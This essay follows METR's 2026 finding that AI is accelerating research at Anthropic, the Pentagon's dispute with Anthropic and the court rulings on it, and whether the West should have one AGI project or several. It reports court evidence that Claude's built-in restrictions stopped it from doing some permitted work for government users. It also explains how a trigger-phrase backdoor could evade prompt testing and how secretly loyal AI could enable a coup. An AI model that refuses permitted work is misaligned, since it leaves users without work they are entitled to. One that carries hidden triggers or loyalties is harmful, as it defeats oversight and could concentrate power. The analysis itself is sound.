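METR also studied whether AI was already speeding up research inside a leading company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

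The main public measurement uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
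| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

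The acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from public models alone that progress was steady except for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The first general AI could therefore spend months doing research inside a company before any customer used it.

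Outsiders can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

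The redactions affect the forecast more than the measurement. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR had good evidence that, for example, compute for experiments was not running short.

Anthropic had made a more modest claim in a public document in August, writing that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

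In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic, in an early November securities filing, said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She judges from METR's public findings that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

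### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra points out that for progress to double, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half of the earlier pace and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes, as in the square-root formula above, that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of that number, or four- to ninefold. Since the easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, she settles on roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

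A tenfold gain in this sense is better than having ten times as many employees, because the extra employees would need managing and would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes in the outside world.

The estimate is sensitive to its starting point. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same steps imply that algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast and labour is a little over three times as productive. Employees' impressions of their own speed are also weak evidence for the estimate, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

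Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assessment does not show that it will. Eth and Davidson's formula describes AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, whereas Anthropic's compute was still growing and people still directed the work. Under those conditions, the pace could double with *r* above or below 1. A better test would be whether progress kept speeding up after AI had taken over most of the work and growth in compute had slowed.

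### Open-ended work and slow organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being anything like a separate species.

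Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. The researchers want to know how to make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in simulation, and they criticise both people who dismiss such obstacles and people who use them to defend the status quo.

This argument about organisations applies mostly to transformative AI. It gives little reason to doubt that a company could build general AI first, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without a clinical trial or a regulator's approval. But if the argument is right, economy-wide effects could come years later and through another organisation's product.

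Kapoor and colleagues also claim there is a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. This challenges the premise that AI can do the research needed to improve it, and is consistent with METR's finding about the evaluations that models designed. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 do little to rebut this challenge, because a computer could check them line by line.

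Yet AI could greatly speed up research even if it couldn't do all of it. People could choose the questions and judge the results while agents wrote the code and ran the experiments. The work left to people would then limit the speedup. If Cotra's figure of ten is right, the work AI cannot speed up takes at most a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. For a speedup much larger than tenfold, agents would have to take over some of the judgement. The rejected papers are therefore stronger evidence against a runaway loop than against the acceleration METR measured, and that evidence may soon be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

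### What business adoption measures

How many businesses use AI, and how often, is poor evidence about its general ability. A firm may avoid a capable model because of privacy rules, cost or habit, and another may use a very limited one to summarise its email. Adoption is much better evidence about whether AI has become transformative, since a system that few firms relied on could not be doing most paid work.

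Adoption affects what AI can do indirectly, because customers' payments help fund the next model. But revenue can grow quickly while the number of users grows slowly, if existing customers spend more. Agents make this likely, since a programmer who runs several all day uses far more computing than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question. AI companies are probably among the heaviest users. The first very large effects of AI may therefore appear in AI research, well before most offices have changed much.

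## Government power over AI built by companies

Companies lead in building general AI, but the first company to build it might not stay in control of it. A government could refuse to buy the model, restrict who may use it, compel the company to supply it, or take over the company. In 2026 the American government refused to buy Anthropic's models, restricted who could use them, and threatened to compel the company to supply them.

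### Five means of control

Whoever holds a model's weights can copy it, run it and train it further. A company that sells access through its own servers keeps the weights and can cut off any customer. It gives up that power if it installs a copy on the customer's network, and nobody can recall the weights once the company publishes them.

A model's weights are useless without computers to run them. The owner of a data centre can stop a model by switching off the machines it runs on, and many developers rent at least some of their machines from cloud companies.

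Terms of use are a contract about what customers may do with a model. They give the developer less control than holding the weights does, because the developer has to discover a breach and then sue or stop supplying the customer.

Governments have legal authority. They can ban a sale, put their own orders first or seize property, though courts may stop them.

The people who understand a model are the hardest part to take over. A government that seized the weights and some computers could run the model within days, but it would still need experienced staff to work out why the model misbehaved or to train a better one.

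| Means of control | Military programme | State-run project | Company robot | Company software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Armed forces, sometimes also a contractor | Government | Robot maker or its model supplier, and sometimes the buyer | Developer, or anyone if it publishes them |
| Compute | Armed forces or a cloud company | Government or the companies it directs | Developer for training, often the buyer for the robot's own computer | Developer and cloud companies |
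| Terms of use | Military orders | Government | Robot maker and its model supplier | Developer |
| Legal authority | Government | Government | Governments of the maker's and buyer's countries | Governments where the developer works and sells |
| Expert staff | Contractors and military laboratories | Laboratories, contractors and companies | Robot maker and its model supplier | Developer |

A government that runs its own programme rarely has to use its legal powers, because it already decides what the model is for. With a company's model, it has to bargain with the company or use those powers. Robots are harder for most governments to control because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. A country that imports them can seize the machines but cannot give orders to the people who write their software.

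### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses that its commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

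For a long time the Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of its $200 million AI agreements.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

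Anthropic had a different reason for each prohibition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would do little to protect Americans from such surveillance.

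In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the argument was largely about who should decide. Hegseth believed a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

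Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon had reason to worry, even if Anthropic meant this as flexibility, because a commander in the middle of an operation cannot depend on a supplier answering the phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more broadly that the armed forces face too much uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

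The Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

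### The designation of March 2026

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity was unrelated to defence.

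The effects spread quickly, according to the district court. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cut off access to Anthropic's models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used them. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it could lose at least half of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

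Michael wrote a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters, each under a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Two courts therefore heard the dispute.

Negotiations continued after Michael's memo of 2 March, which described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

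### What Anthropic could still do to Claude

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Whether Anthropic could do this depended on who held the working copy of the model.

Anthropic's part in the deployment ended once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It could not open, alter or shut down the deployed model, or see what the Pentagon's users typed. A monitoring program inside Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. The company therefore had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions. The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers later told the court that access to a deployed model was not the department's real concern.

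They argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with the next version. A developer cannot patch a model's weights like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, mostly by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its replies with those of earlier models and of people. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers replied that a model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware.

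They had a point, because a tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Suppose a developer trained a model to fail only when given a particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ such phrases, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. But any developer could hide such a fault, including the ones the Pentagon preferred to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models of its kind.

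The Pentagon could have removed the risk of tampering by keeping its existing copy and refusing updates, but that copy would soon have been out of date. At the pace in METR's earlier results, a copy frozen for a year could handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest models could. Holding the weights therefore gave the Pentagon control of one version, while Anthropic's staff still determined what later versions would be.

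### Two courts and two laws

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. A panel of the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | District court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
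| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" that could deny the product's function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Lawful, because of the need to act quickly |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

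Most of the difference comes from the definitions. Section 3252 is about an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin concluded that Congress had meant covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Nothing showed that he had seriously considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, rather than from the intelligence official the regulations specify.

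Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) has the fullest account of the second ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require bad motives. He reasoned that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but its training shapes Claude's behaviour and can stop the model from doing what the Pentagon wants. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber", because it would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

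The majority also had some practical evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

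That evidence shows a risk of inconvenience more clearly than a risk of sabotage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude when it met the refusals Lin examined, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to interfere with it.

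Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law alongside nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive acts. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they conflict on motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's posts about Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and on the memo, in which Michael listed the public dispute among his reasons for distrust. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Lin's finding fits the timing better, because Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in its contracts for two years and the first talk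 of a supply-chain risk came only after the dispute became public. But the D.C. Circuit's view explains why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic and not against other critics of its AI policy.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run for it. Lin's ruling blocks both Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order. Lin also said the Pentagon had always been free to choose a different supplier.

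Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

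Delays in court favour the government. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order of 8 April in which the same three judges, including Henderson, refused to suspend the designation while they considered it. They weighed one company's financial loss against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. A court that reasons this way may eventually rule for a company, but by then the military could have replaced that company's product with a rival's.

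### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, while both cases were under way, the US government issued an export-control directive on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive limited access by foreign nationals, but the models went offline for everyone, including Americans. Access partly returned on 26 June, and the government lifted the directive on 30 June.

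A limit on foreign nationals affects so many users because online services seldom know their users' citizenship. An internet address or payment card gives a rough idea of where someone is, but millions of foreign citizens live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. Blocking foreign addresses is not enough, because under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. A bank may also connect a model to software that thousands of its employees use, in which case the developer sees only the bank's account. Checking everyone's passport would take time, and until a developer had done so, the safest way to comply would be to shut off access for everyone.

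The main argument for export controls on a model is that a hostile state could otherwise use it through an ordinary account. This matters most for models that are good at breaking into computers, such as Mythos 5. But a sudden shutdown also takes the model away from people using it to find and fix security flaws, and foreign customers who have lost access once may switch to a Chinese model whose weights they can download. A government could try to reduce these harms by exempting approved organisations or by giving developers time to check who their users are.

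The directive could take effect so widely because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, people around the world would have kept their copies, and the company could not have switched them off even if ordered to. Keeping the weights private gives a developer more control over its customers, but it also lets its government affect all of them by pressuring the developer alone.

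### Public ownership

Some people want the public to own some or all of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake. A stake could give the public a share of the profits, influence over decisions, or both. If the government held half the shares but had no votes, it would receive half of any dividends but have no say in what the company trained. If its shares carried ordinary votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

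How the government gets its stake matters too. Suppose a company is worth $800 billion. Buying half would cost $400 billion, which is more than three years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate, scaled to today's GDP. Alternatively, a law could make the company issue one new share to the government for every existing share. The public would then own half without paying, and existing owners' stakes would halve. Those owners would certainly challenge this in court as a seizure of property, and investors might put less money into the next data centre.

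Nationalisation would go further and give the government the weights, the computers and the final decision about how to use them. Its supporters can argue that whoever controls a technology with such large effects should answer to voters, and that private executives have no mandate to decide what an army may do. They can cite the Pentagon dispute, in which Amodei was setting limits on the use of force that no legislature had adopted.

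The same dispute is also the best evidence for opponents of nationalisation. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it was independent, and it could then ask a judge to review the officials' actions. The head of a nationalised laboratory who refused would probably lose the job. Public ownership makes a model answerable to voters only if Congress and the courts can see what officials do with it, and they would have difficulty seeing this if the model were a secret military system.

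Researchers could still leave if a government took a 50% stake in their company or fully nationalised it. Some of the people the government would need might object to a takeover, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit even though Anthropic competed with their employers.

### Whether the first builder would keep control

A company's ability to resist the government depends heavily on whether anyone else can supply something similar. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. With these alternatives, the government could exclude Anthropic and lose only one good model. Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and most of its customers.

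The first company with general AI might have no equal for months, and the government would then have much more to lose by excluding it. Something like this happened in April, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the district court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using the model. Less than two months earlier, Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

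A government that badly wanted a model but could not agree on terms with the company would have more reason to compel the company to supply it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so neither court had to decide whether the law can force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Even if it can, the government would find it much easier to enforce an order to hand over a finished model than an order to make a better one. Officials can check that they have received the weights, but they would struggle to tell whether reluctant researchers were doing their best work.

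General AI might also stay inside the company at first, doing research. Excluding the developer from government contracts would do little to stop that, apart from reducing the revenue that pays for it. Export rules could do more if they limited access for foreign employees as well as foreign customers, because that would keep the company's many foreign researchers away from its best model.

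## One project or several

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic in 2026 because other American companies sold similar models. If only one organisation had general AI, its customers would have no other supplier, and outsiders would have no comparable system to check it against. A state project tends to leave one organisation with general AI, while the company route tends to lead several to develop it at about the same time.

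A state effort tends towards a single project because most of its advantage would come from pooling the companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates that advantage at about a year of progress. Companies working separately have progressed at a similar pace. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

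Rising costs could drive some of those companies out. But Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), see no reason for the number to fall to one. For example, if general AI earned $300 billion a year and each project cost $100 billion, the market could support three. Competition law also discourages monopolies. A government that wanted a single project would therefore probably have to create it, by merging the companies or closing all but the leader. Even then, it would be the only project in the West, since China would still have its own.

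Hadshar and Davidson ask how such a merger would affect racing between developers, the concentration of power and the theft of weights.

### Racing

A developer that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skip tests and put its staff and chips into capability rather than safety. With a single Western project, that pressure would come only from abroad. Forethought doubts that this would make a large difference. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can recognize them.

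Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence comes from his own company's hiring, so it is hard to judge whether the effect outweighs the pressure to cut corners.

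The race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. A country that is a year ahead can spend up to a year on safety before its rival catches up, so moving faster early could allow a slower pace later. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and pooling compute could roughly double it. But if China merged its own companies in response, the lead might not grow. A merged American project would also have more bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas, and China might try to hold it back, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a large lead.

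### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the trade-off between safety and speed into a simple mathematical model. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI works safely if the team wins.
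- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.
- *µ* is the importance of capability. When it is low, a team can gain a lot of ground by cutting corners.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

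Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. The team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams keep cutting. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, the teams settle at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

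The chance of disaster rises when teams have more information. If each team knows its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half its capability (*s* = *c*/2), so weaker teams take more risks. The winner's capability averages 2/3, its safety averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%. The same formulas give the other rows of this table.

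| Case | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A merger would reduce the number of teams, which usually lowers risk, but it could also raise enmity. Suppose five companies regard each other's success as a mild loss, with enmity (*e*) at 0.3. If they know nothing about capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If two national projects replace them, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

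The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, so a rival that is a month behind gets nothing. It also assumes that full safety removes all the risk and only slows a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose it. A real project, though, might face a political deadline, or might not know how to make its AI safe at any speed. Teams in the model know the odds, but an overconfident developer would take more risk than the model predicts. The model also leaves out any rewards for being careful, which might come from customers, recruits or regulators.

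*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether racing is in a country's interest. It first sets out the view of racing's supporters as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this leaves out much of the danger to the racer, including loss of control and a preventive attack by a frightened rival. If those dangers cut the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2, a country would do better to hold back if it expected its rival to hold back, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. The problem would then be a lack of trust, which inspections can help with.

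### Concentration of power

A merger would combine the compute and staff of several organisations in one. It would also remove the outsiders best placed to expose the project's mistakes, since few people beyond the rival companies have the expertise. The project would have less reason to sell its best models cheaply or quickly, or to sell them at all, so the rest of the world would have worse access to AI. It would probably be closer to the government than any one of several companies, because a president has limited time and attention to divide among them.

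Careful design could limit these effects. The law could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought considers such rules weaker than real competition, because a government can repeal a rule, while a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival.

### How a small group could seize power

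The extreme case is a coup. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the country running. Some may refuse, and leaders who expect refusals may not try. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of those people. They identify three conditions that would make a coup easier:

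- AI systems are openly loyal to one leader, and obey even unlawful orders.
- AI systems are secretly loyal to someone who influenced their training, and behave normally until that person needs them.
- A small group has exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

| Builder | Open loyalty to a leader | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military programme | Likely, if designers put obedience to commanders above the law | Hard to detect, because few outsiders can inspect the system | Likely while the programme is secret |
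| Single state-run project | Depends on who can give the system orders | Hard to detect, because no rival has the same expertise | Likely, because nobody else sells a similar model |
| Several software companies | Possible inside a company, but it has no army | Serious if armed forces use the company's model | Probably brief, because rivals are months behind |
| Robot maker | Possible, and the robots could use force | Serious if the maker can update robots it has sold | Unlikely, unless it also builds a leading model |

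A military programme comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and it already controls weapons. The head of a software company would need another way to acquire military force, such as a hidden loyalty in the models that the armed forces use. Later models could inherit that loyalty if the first ones helped to train them. Buying from several developers reduces this danger, because one company's hidden loyalty would affect only some of the systems.

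The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a version of the same problem. A model that refuses unlawful orders acts as a conscientious soldier would, and Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. But developers create such refusals through training, which could also create a secret loyalty. The Pentagon can't find every hidden fault by testing prompts, so it would have to rely partly on independent experts who could inspect how the company trained the model.

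### Theft of weights

A thief with enough computers can run a stolen copy of a model, so theft can turn one project into two. Theft can also wipe out a country's lead, which is a reason to race harder even before anything has been stolen.

AI companies' security was poor when researchers first ranked it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company met even the third of five levels of protection defined by RAND, an American research institute. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and only the top levels are meant to stop states. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help.

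A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money for each, and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it sooner and with more effort. A very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones combined, because the number of employees and buildings grows with its size. Forethought argues that the government could instead supply strong security to several companies, or require it of them. The companies would have good reason to comply if they could not sell their models otherwise.

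Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, since a thief needs just one good model. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would be safer unless its greater value to thieves raised its chance of theft above 41%. The critics' argument is stronger while the leading companies are so close together, because a thief who copied the third-best model would be only a few months behind the best.

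Forethought concludes that a single project would be harder to steal from but that thieves would try harder, and it does not know which effect is larger. It expects merging projects to do more to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

### The tentative case against one project

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought conclude that a single Western project would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. They expect a merger to provoke China into moving faster, so it would not greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI or make the United States much more likely to finish first. They think regulation and government security could make separate companies reasonably safe. They are very unsure about this, but argue that nobody should be very confident in favour of a merger.

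The choice between one project and several depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who put it at 50% would worry more about whether anyone could control the AI than about who did. That person might accept a dangerous concentration of power if merging the projects made development slower and more careful. A merger intended to win a race would aim to speed development up.

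Hadshar and Davidson think the number of projects matters less than how well they are set up. A single project could answer to Congress and the courts or only to a few officials, and a group of companies could be under strict rules or none.

### Designs between one and several

Forethought suggests a central project that would do only pretraining and safety testing. The project would have to give many companies access to models nearly as capable as its best, and the companies would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, companies could keep training their own models but would need a central body's approval for any model much more capable than existing ones.

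A third option is to require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew fifteenfold a year, the rule would keep rivals with enough chips within about ten months of the leader. But the rule would make theft easier, because more projects would hold powerful weights.

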